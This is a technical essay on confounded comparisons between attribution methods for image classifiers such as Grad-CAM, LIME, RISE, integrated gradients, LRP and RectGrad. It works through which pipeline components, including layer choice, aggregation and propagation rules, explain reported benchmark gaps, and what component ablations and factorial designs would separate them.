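# Confounded comparisons between explanation methods and the component ablations that would separate them

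## What an explanation pipeline contains and when a comparison is confounded

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores are laid over the image as colours to form a heatmap. In a typical example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), ResNet50, a widely used classifier, predicted that a photograph of several sheep also contained a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and the heatmap for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few black sheep.

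A heatmap like this is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes. Researchers have proposed many ways of making one, and benchmarks rank whole explanation pipelines. A pipeline is the full sequence of choices that turns a model and an input into an explanation, and each replaceable choice is a component. If two pipelines differ in several components, their scores alone don't show which component caused the gap, yet papers have often attributed it to one.

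The problem also arises outside image explanation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal parts of a network all use the same few techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

### The steps of a pipeline

A pipeline begins with the output to be explained. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, then pass the scores through a softmax layer, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one. A class's probability can therefore rise because the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score for that reason. LRP, described below, also starts from the output with any softmax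 layer removed, according to *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*. RISE uses the probability.

The next component is unit selection, the choice of the layer, channels, neurons or learned features on which the explanation is computed or through which its signal passes. Simonyan and colleagues traced the signal back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped at the last convolutional layer, arguing that it combines high-level content with some spatial information. This changes the task, because a method applied so late explains a much shallower network, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. In language models, the units may come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations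 as a sparse sum of learned directions, called features.

The propagation rule determines how a signal travels back from the output to the chosen units. The plain gradient is the simplest rule. It measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and it has a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the function is already flat at 2, so the gradient there gives $x$ no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, all black) to the input $x$:

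$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and share it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic form, neuron $i$ receives from a neuron $k$ above it

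$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a$ is a neuron's activation and $w$ a connection weight. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints and leave the algorithm open, so several rules qualify and the name "LRP" alone does not fix this component.

Other pipelines use only the network's inputs and outputs. They alter the image, run the model again and record the new output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out random sets of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), then fits a sparse linear model to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. RISE multiplies the image by random masks that darken parts of it.

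Aggregation reduces many values at one position to a single score. A colour pixel has three values, and a position in a convolutional layer has one for every channel, often hundreds. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of each channel map $A^k$, which gives one weight per channel, and then sums the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

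The aggregation step affects scores. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) treat aggregation as a separate phase and test the gradient with two versions of it. On ResNet50, taking the largest magnitude across channels located objects correctly 83.9% of the time, and summing across channels did so 80.0% of the time, with each version measured at its best layer.

The last component is upsampling and smoothing. In the original paper, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 map, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the input image. LIME copies each superpixel's score to all the pixels inside it, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes. RISE instead enlarges its masks before the model receives the masked image. It draws a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, interpolates it to 256 by 256, and crops a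 224 by 224 window at a random offset.

| Method | Output explained | Unit selection | Propagation rule or perturbation | Aggregation | Upsampling or smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Raw class score | Input pixels | Gradient, one backward pass | Largest magnitude over colour channels | No upsampling; average over ten crops |
| Grad-CAM | Raw class score | Last convolutional layer | Gradient, back to that layer only | Weighted sum of channels, negatives set to zero | Bilinear, from 14×14 |
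| Integrated gradients | Class probability | Input pixels | Gradients along a path from a black image | Combination over colour channels | None |
| LRP | Raw class score | Input pixels, by way of every layer | Proportional shares, total conserved | Sum over colour channels | None |
| LIME | Class probability | Superpixels | Greying out random sets of superpixels | One linear coefficient per superpixel | Same score for every pixel in a superpixel |
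| RISE | Class probability | Cells of a random 7×7 grid | Darkening with random masks | Average of masks, weighted by the model's output | Bilinear, applied to the masks |

Any two rows differ in at least two columns, and most pairs in three or more. Even the plain gradient and LRP, which are close neighbours here, differ in more than the propagation rule. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared them on three image collections and found LRP better. But they merged the gradient's colour channels with a norm, which discards signs, and LRP's with a sum, which keeps them. They list the sum among LRP's advantages, although gradients can be summed too.

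### How explanations get a score

Localisation tests check whether the map highlights the object. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit when its hottest pixel lies inside the region that a human annotator marked. Deletion tests remove pixels from hottest to coolest and track how fast the class probability falls, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion tests add pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Retraining tests train a new classifier on images with pixels removed, so that a drop in accuracy cannot result merely from the model not having been trained on such images.

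Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted empirical scoring because, they reported, every test they could think of failed to distinguish between artifacts of the altered images, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, for example that the attributions must add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. The axioms help with the propagation rule but don't settle the rest of the pipeline, since they apply to the score of each colour value separately, before the channels are merged into a picture.

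### One difference, several unknowns

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On ResNet50, RISE had better scores for deletion (0.108 against 0.122) and insertion (0.727 against 0.694). The paper attributes LIME's inferior maps to its reliance on superpixels, which may well be right. But RISE also used 8,000 masked images per explanation, while LIME used 1,000. RISE's masks have soft edges while superpixels have hard ones, and RISE takes a weighted average while LIME fits a regression. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

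This is a confounded comparison: the two pipelines differ in several components, so the difference in score cannot be assigned to one of them. Suppose they differ in three. Write $Y_{abc}$ for the score of a pipeline, with 0 for a component as the old pipeline has it and 1 for the new. The benchmark measures

$$\Delta = Y_{111} - Y_{000}$$

The benchmark includes two of the eight possible combinations. Fully explaining how the eight scores differ requires estimating seven quantities: an effect for each of the three components, an interaction for each of the three pairs, and an interaction among all three. The two available scores provide only one measured difference from which to estimate them.

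With two components, A and B, the algebra is short enough to write out. The main effect of a component is the average change in score when that component changes, taken over the settings of the other:

$$M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{01})\big], \qquad M_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10})\big]$$

The interaction is the extent to which the effect of A depends on the setting of B:

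$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

Adding the two main effects gives $M_A + M_B = Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, which is the difference the benchmark reports. The comparison therefore determines the sum of the main effects but not the size of each. The interaction does not appear in this difference, so adding test images cannot recover it. A factorial design can recover all three quantities because it also runs the two intermediate combinations, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$.

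The most familiar mistake is to credit A when $M_A$ is near zero and B produced the gain. Machine learning has a history of such misattributions. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers too often propose many tweaks at once without the experiments that would show which one mattered. They suspected that peer review encourages this by rewarding technical novelty. In their main example, a study of language models, Melis and colleagues found that a run of published improvements credited to new architectures came from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When the models were tuned equally, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

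A cancelled effect is harder to notice because it leaves no gain to explain. If $M_A$ is positive and $M_B$ equally negative, the benchmark shows a tie, and researchers drop the helpful component along with the harmful one.

Researchers can also measure an effect correctly and then claim too much for it. The gain from A is $M_A + I/2$ when B has its new setting and $M_A - I/2$ when B has its old one. If the interaction is large, A may help in one pipeline and have no effect, or do harm, in another. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions seems to be an example. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it works at the last convolutional layer, but that at most earlier layers the resulting map locates objects less well than pointing at the centre of the image.

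### Changing one component at a time

The usual remedy is a component ablation, an experiment that removes, replaces or randomises one component and holds the rest fixed. Selvaraju and colleagues published a set of them for Grad-CAM, scored by how often a box drawn from the heatmap missed the object:

| Version of Grad-CAM | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| As published | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
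| Largest gradient per channel instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |

Discarding negative totals, the last operation in the aggregation formula, lowers error by 15 points. In the paper's headline comparison, Grad-CAM beats the plain gradient by less than five points (56.51% error against 61.12%). These figures are only roughly comparable, because the headline test used ten crops per image and the ablations used one. Still, a step that few readers would consider the point of the method appears to matter about three times as much as the gap between the methods. The two methods in the headline comparison also drew their boxes differently, which the table of methods doesn't show. The plain gradient's boxes came from a colour segmentation of the image, and Grad-CAM's came from a simple threshold on the map.

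Each of these ablations changes one thing in the full pipeline, so it measures a main effect mixed with half an interaction. The ablations cannot show how two changes would combine. Despite their criticisms, Lipton and Steinhardt add that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require more computing than a group has.

Components also cannot always be separated cleanly. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME on a classifier of scanned documents and changed only the segmentation, the step that cuts the page into regions. Replacing SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, with boxes drawn around the text improved insertion from 0.374 to 0.764 and deletion from 0.089 to 0.031. It also raised the rank correlation between repeated runs from 0.792 to 0.933. Telnoff and colleagues attribute these gains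 to regions that respect the structure of a document.

But a new segmentation also changes the number of regions, and with it the number of coefficients that LIME estimates. The most repeatable explanations in the study, at 0.975, came from a 4 by 4 grid that ignores the text. When the authors combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement between runs fell steadily from 0.875 to 0.615. For repeatability at least, having fewer regions explains the results about as well as having better ones. Separating the two effects would require comparing different kinds of segmentation with the same number of regions.

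## Layer choice in comparisons of Grad-CAM with input gradients

The layer is easier to vary separately than LIME's regions, because most gradient-based methods can be applied at any layer of a network. But by convention, Grad-CAM is applied to the last convolutional layer and other gradient methods to the input pixels, so the usual comparison changes both the layer and the method.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) reports a typical comparison, using the pointing game on the 4,952 test images of VOC07, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. On VGG16, an older classifier, the plain gradient scored 76.3% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. On ResNet50 the scores were 72.3% and 90.4%. Pointing at the centre of every image scores 69.6%, so the gradient beat this baseline by only 6.7 percentage points on VGG16 and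 2.7 on ResNet50.

Claims about faithfulness have also rested on comparisons that change the method and the layer together. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when a patch covers part of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient read at the pixels, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. But occlusion maps made with patches are coarse, so a map from a late layer may resemble them more simply because it is coarse too.

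### Every method at the same depth

Rao and colleagues separated layer from method by cutting the network in two:

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

The front part of the network, $f_{\text{pre}}$, counts as fixed preprocessing. The attribution method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, with the activations $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ as its input. In Grad-CAM's usual setting, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers, so the method explains only the classifier on top. For gradient methods, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity, so the method explains the whole network. We can move the split between $f_{\text{pre}}$ and $f_{\text{explain}}$ to a different layer without changing the attribution method.

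The experiments computed attributions for VGG19 and ResNet152 at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. The test images were two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs that the model had classified individually with at least 99% confidence. Each method produced 2,000 attributions per test setting. In the basic setting, these were one attribution for each of the four classes in each of 500 grids. Bilinear interpolation enlarged the maps from inner layers to the size of the grid, 448 by 448 pixels.

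The localisation score for photograph $i$ is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside it:

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4}$$

Here $P_j$ is the sum of the positive pixel scores inside photograph $j$, one of the four in the grid. A map that puts all its positive score in the correct photograph scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

A low score on such a grid is ambiguous, because a faithful heatmap can also get one. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, for example, the network may count features of one dog as evidence for the other, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight both. To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues built a second test, DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, which receives only that photograph's features. The other three photographs cannot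 influence that head's output, so any attribution they get is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test can detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the model used it.

DiFull's ground truth establishes which regions cannot matter, but not which pixels matter inside the connected photograph. Gradient methods also pass it almost automatically, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected region is exactly zero, so even a very noisy gradient map can score close to 1. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

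### Agreement at the final layer

On the ordinary grids, the gradient methods did badly at the input. Their positive attribution fell outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it. For integrated gradients and for input-times-gradient, which multiplies each value by its gradient, scores then rose steadily with depth. At the final layer both came close to Grad-CAM. Occlusion, which uses no gradients, also improved towards the final layer, so the benefit of a late layer is not peculiar to gradients. (LRP, in the configuration they mainly used, scored well at all three depths.)

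Using the same layer also increased the methods' agreement on individual images. Rao and colleagues correlated localisation scores across the VGG19 grids to test whether methods did well on the same ones. The rank correlation between integrated gradients at the input and Grad-CAM at the final layer was only 0.30. With every method at the final layer, all the correlations were moderate to strong, and integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and Grad-CAM were among the most strongly correlated methods.

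*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found the same pattern on the smaller networks VGG11 and ResNet18. Its introduction says some differences between methods essentially vanish, while its conclusion claims only that the gap narrows considerably. The weaker wording is safer because of the networks used.

On a ResNet the agreement at the final layer is a matter of algebra. These networks average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all $Z$ positions and then apply one linear layer:

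$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \ \text{ at every position}$$

Because the gradients at this layer are equal across positions, averaging them changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and input-times-gradient both give the map $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k$. The only difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, which doesn't affect the localisation score. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives this map, since the gradient is constant along the path. The plain gradient contains no information about location because it is the same at every position.

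Rao and colleagues repeated their experiment on seven architectures, five of which end in this way. Only VGG11 and VGG19, which have several fully connected layers after the last convolution, could have produced a disagreement. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient come close to Grad-CAM on those two networks, so the finding stands. But the two are closely related, so the evidence is much less varied than seven architectures would suggest.

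The methods' names partly hide the role of layer choice. Rao and colleagues point out that input-times-gradient at the final layer had already appeared as DetGrad-CAM. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, derived the same product by removing the averaging step from Grad-CAM, and named it HiResCAM. They prove that it coincides with Grad-CAM at the last layer of networks like ResNet, and note that HiResCAM at the input would be input-times-gradient. Pipelines that differ only in layer have therefore received different names, which makes it easy to attribute an effect of the layer to the method.

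### What averaging over positions does

Grad-CAM still differed from the gradient methods in two ways when they were compared at the same layer. It scored poorly at every depth except near the final layer, and it scored poorly on DiFull even at the final layer. Both problems occur because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which at an early layer discards the only class-specific information about location. Every position then has the same weights, so any variation across the map must come from the activations. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that this works only if the activations distinguish between classes, and they show that a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations is more accurate at deeper layers. If a channel responds to both dogs and cats, no single weight can make it highlight only the cat. In the extreme case, the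 input, the channels are red, green and blue, and Grad-CAM uses three constants to mix the colours of the photograph. On VGG19, its median localisation score at the input was below the 0.25 that a uniform map scores.

On DiFull, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes it to give attribution to the wrong photograph. When the top-left photograph is being explained, the gradient is zero in the other three, but the average over the whole grid is not, and Grad-CAM multiplies that average by the activations everywhere. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class and activates the same channels, so it receives attribution too. If the two photographs activated those channels equally, Grad-CAM would score about 0.5. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, does not have this problem, which is good evidence that the averaging is responsible.

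Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, confirmed the fault in a network trained with a blind spot. They took a VGG-like classifier and fixed at zero the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last convolutional layer to the rest of the network, so the bottom 24% of the image cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without this constraint. They tested it on 100 composites of two photographs and 100 generated pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part.

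Their measure divides the magnitude of the heatmap in the invisible part by the magnitude of the whole, where magnitude is the square root of the summed squares. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated pictures. HiResCAM necessarily scored 0.0% on both because the gradients in the blocked rows are zero. A uniform map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM puts less weight on the invisible part than on the rest, but it still highlights an animal that the network has no access to.

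Removing the averaging from Grad-CAM lowers scores on other measures. Draelos and Carin modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM and the version without averaging would differ, and measured how well each heatmap, cut off at its best threshold, overlapped the outline of the object. Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. In a separate test, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the highlight beyond what the model used, and that this happens to cover more of the object. They reject overlap as a test of faithfulness because a model may recognise a train by its tracks.

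### Each method at its best layer

Rao and colleagues compared the methods at a fixed layer. Rebuffi and colleagues instead used the best layer for each method, and also split the methods into two phases, extraction and aggregation. In the extraction phase, they imagine inserting a layer that leaves the activations unchanged, and ask how a training step would adjust its parameters. All positions share these parameters, so the adjustment is a sum of the contributions from each position.

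The kind of layer inserted determines the contribution at each position. Let $g_u$ be the vector of gradients at position $u$, with one entry per channel, and let $x_u$ be the activations there. A layer that adds zero to each channel gives $g_u$, while one that multiplies each channel by one gives the elementwise product $g_u \odot x_u$. The plain gradient method takes the largest magnitude in $g_u$. The method Rebuffi and colleagues call linear approximation sums the entries of $g_u \odot x_u$, which makes it input-times-gradient. Grad-CAM fits the framework only in networks such as ResNets, because in other networks its averaging mixes the positions before each position's contribution can be extracted.

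They scored the methods with the pointing game on VOC07. An image is "difficult" if the object covers less than a quarter of it and an object of another class is present.

| Map | VGG16: best layer | All images (%) | Difficult (%) | ResNet50: best layer | All images (%) | Difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, largest magnitude | Last convolutional | 86.6 | 66.4 | Second of four stages | 83.9 | 70.3 |
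| Gradient, sum | Early | 76.8 | 57.9 | Second of four stages | 80.0 | 62.9 |
| Gradient times activation, sum | Last convolutional | 86.4 | 74.5 | Last stage | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional | 86.6 | 74.0 | Last stage | 90.3 | 82.3 |

The table lists the layers that did best across all images. On the difficult images, the gradient's best layer in VGG16 was slightly earlier.

These scores are comparable with those of Fong and colleagues because both groups used the same software and test images, and their Grad-CAM results agree to within 0.1 points. On VGG16, taking the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of the input raises its score from 76.3% to 86.6%, matching Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, using the best layer closes 11.6 points of the 18.1-point gap. On the difficult images, however, Grad-CAM still leads by 7.6 points on VGG16. If a picture contains one large object,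 almost any signal from a late layer will point to it. Telling two objects apart is harder for a map that uses magnitudes, because it treats evidence against a class the same way as evidence for it.

Changing the aggregation from the largest magnitude to the sum lowers the gradient's best score on VGG16 from 86.6% to 76.8%. The best layer also moves from the last convolutional layer to an early one, so the 9.8-point drop appears to confound aggregation with layer choice. It still bounds the effect of aggregation at both layers. The summed gradient does not exceed 76.8% at any layer tested, so switching to the sum must lower the score by at least 9.8 points at the last convolutional layer. The largest-magnitude version does not exceed 86.6% at any layer tested, so the switch lowers the score by at most 9.8 points at the early layer. On ResNet50, both versions do best at the same stage, so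 the 3.9-point drop there is a cleaner estimate of the effect of aggregation.

Holding the layer fixed at the last convolution also shows which part of Grad-CAM accounts for its score on VGG16. The summed gradient scores at most 76.8%. Multiplying by the activations raises this to 86.4%, a gain of at least 9.6 points. Averaging the gradients over positions, the step that distinguishes Grad-CAM from input-times-gradient, then adds 0.2 points on all images, bringing the score to 86.6%, but lowers it by 0.5 points on the difficult ones. However, the gradient also reaches 86.6% without activations if it is aggregated by largest magnitude, so the benefit of multiplying by them depends heavily on the aggregation, which a comparison of whole methods would not have shown.

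The "best layer" results need some caution because the layer was chosen separately for each method. Rebuffi and colleagues report the best layers and the scores on the same VOC07 test set and describe no separate images for choosing the layer. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, and this favours the gradient because the original paper had already settled on a layer for Grad-CAM. The inflation is probably small. With 4,952 images, the sampling error of a score near 85% is roughly half a point, or somewhat more because the score averages over classes of unequal size. An error of that size could affect whether two methods tie exactly, but it could not produce a gain of ten points.

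A more serious limitation is that the two methods do best at different layers. The remaining 6.4-point gap on ResNet50 is between the gradient at the second stage and Grad-CAM at the last. No single layer would be fair to both, because the gradient is flat at the last stage and Grad-CAM does badly at most earlier ones. The difference between the methods depends so strongly on the layer that a single number for it has little meaning on this network.

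### Whether the same layer is a fair test

One could object that a benchmark should test methods as people use them. People use input gradients to find out which pixels mattered. A gradient map from the last convolutional layer is coarse and explains only the layers after it, so its good score doesn't help them.

Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off for users to decide: maps computed near the input explain more of the network in finer detail but localise poorly. That is reasonable for choosing between finished tools, but it doesn't justify the usual comparison, in which a coarse explanation of a small part of the network is judged better than a fine explanation of all of it because it localises better. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map and stretches it over the image, so it isn't a pixel-level explanation either. Users who need an explanation of the whole network should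 compare methods at the input, where Grad-CAM does very badly. Those content with a coarse map can use input-times-gradient at the final layer, which localises about as well and also passes DiFull.

The objection does expose a weakness in the same-layer design, because changing the layer changes several things at once. A later layer leaves less of the network to explain, supplies more object-specific activations, and makes the map coarser. Rao and colleagues varied all three together. Coarseness alone may explain much of the layer's effect, since heavily blurring integrated gradients at the input of VGG19 made them score higher than Grad-CAM without any change of layer. Rao and colleagues also took absolute values for the plain gradient but kept the signs for input-times-gradient, so these two methods differed in more than the multiplication.

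A map from the final layer can also mislead about the pixels even when it is exact about that layer. In the network with the blind spot, HiResCAM correctly gave a score of zero to the invisible 24% of the image, but its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace this to the blocked rows of the last layer, which take up a larger share of the map than the invisible strip does of the image. Each unit in that layer draws on a wide patch of pixels, so the unblocked rows still receive information from well below their position. More than a third of the image could therefore influence the prediction but still got a score of zero.

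## Propagation rules and unit selection in guided backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP

In the same-layer comparison, LRP localised well even at the input, where the gradient methods did badly. It differs from them mainly in its propagation rule. Several well-known methods change little more than the rule for one kind of layer, so this component should be easy to test separately, but new rules have usually been introduced with other changes.

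### The rules on one small layer

Let $a_i$ be the output of a ReLU unit and $s_i$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above during the backward pass. Four methods differ in the condition under which the unit passes $s_i$ on instead of blocking it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Plain gradient:}\quad & a_i > 0\\
\text{Deconvolution:}\quad & s_i > 0\\
\text{Guided backpropagation:}\quad & a_i > 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i > 0\\
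\text{RectGrad:}\quad & a_i s_i > \tau
\end{aligned}$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, running a network in reverse to find the image pattern that had activated a unit. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is equivalent to the gradient except at the ReLU. RectGrad, introduced in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019), compares each unit's contribution $a_i s_i$ with a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0$, its condition is the same as guided backpropagation's, because $a_i$ is never negative.

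LRP rules act on the connections between layers. Write $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $w^-$ for the size of a weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Neuron $i$ then receives from neuron $k$ above it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk}\\
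\gamma\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+)}\,R_k\\
z^+\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}\,R_k\\
\alpha\beta\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+} - \beta\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}^-}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1
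\end{aligned}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. It reduces to the ε-rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ is also the z-plus rule.

Suppose four ReLU units feed one output neuron without a bias. Their contributions are 6, 1, −6 and 0, so the output is 1.

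| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight to the output (also the incoming signal) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RectGrad, τ = 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-ε, with ε close to 0 | 6 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | 0.45 | −2.18 | 0 |
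| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.71 | 0.29 | −1 | 0 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient rows contain signals and the LRP rows contain relevance, so only their patterns across units can be compared. Unit C is as strong as unit A but lowers the output. It vanishes under deconvolution, guided backpropagation, RectGrad and z-plus. Deconvolution also sends a strong signal through unit D, which was inactive and contributed nothing.

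### An early factorial study

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, separated these differences early on. They varied three choices: whether the backward pass blocks negative signals, whether it blocks inactive units, and whether a max-pooling layer returns the signal to the position of the maximum or to the centre of its window. They ran all eight combinations, a full factorial design, but judged the results by eye on a picture of a trilobite. Blocking negative signals sharpened the edges most, blocking inactive units came second, and the pooling positions mattered least.

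Mahendran and Vedaldi also fed the heatmaps from three of the combinations to GrabCut, a standard algorithm for cutting out objects, and measured the overlap with the true outlines on 4,276 images. On VGG-16, the plain gradient and the combination equivalent to guided backpropagation both scored 56.3%, deconvolution scored 48.2%, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image scored 46.3%. Blocking inactive units thus raised the score by 8.1 points when negative signals were also blocked. Blocking negative signals, the step with the most visible effect, did not change the score when inactive units were already blocked. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps than with sharp ones. The interaction between the two steps is unknown because there is no score for the fourth combination, which blocks neither.

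They also kept the record of active units and pooling positions from one image and changed the neuron that the map was supposed to explain. Even a random mixture of neurons gave nearly the same map, especially in deep layers. A map can thus look sharp and plausible while depending very little on the output it is meant to explain.

### What RectGrad bundles

RectGrad combines a propagation rule with unit selection. It sets the threshold $\tau$ in each layer to the $q$th percentile of that layer's contributions. Kim and colleagues used $q = 98$ for their visual comparisons, so the signal passed through only the top 2% of units in each layer.

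They considered four criteria for choosing these units: the contribution $a_i s_i$, its absolute value, the activation alone and the signal alone. Their test case was the function

$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4 + b \quad\text{at}\quad (a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4) = (3, 2, 1, 0)$$

If only one unit may pass, each criterion selects a different one. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so the signed contribution selects $a_2$ and the absolute contribution selects $a_3$. The activation alone selects $a_1$, whose contribution is small, and the signal alone selects $a_4$, which is inactive.

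This example rules out the last two criteria fairly convincingly. The argument for using signed rather than absolute contributions is weaker. Kim and colleagues reason that a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the important units are those that raise the score. That defines evidence against a class as unimportant. They supported their choice with sample images comparing RectGrad with a version that used absolute contributions in every layer except the last. That version often highlighted the background, but they did not evaluate it quantitatively.

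Kim and colleagues also examined the effect of the percentile by eye on three photographs of a butterfly, keeping the rule fixed. The maps hardly changed between $q = 20$ and $q = 80$. They suggest this is because most contributions are exactly zero, which keeps the threshold near zero and RectGrad close to guided backpropagation. Above 80 the maps became sparser, and above 95 they highlighted mainly the spots on the wing. Kim and colleagues varied the rule and the percentile only separately, and did not score the resulting maps.

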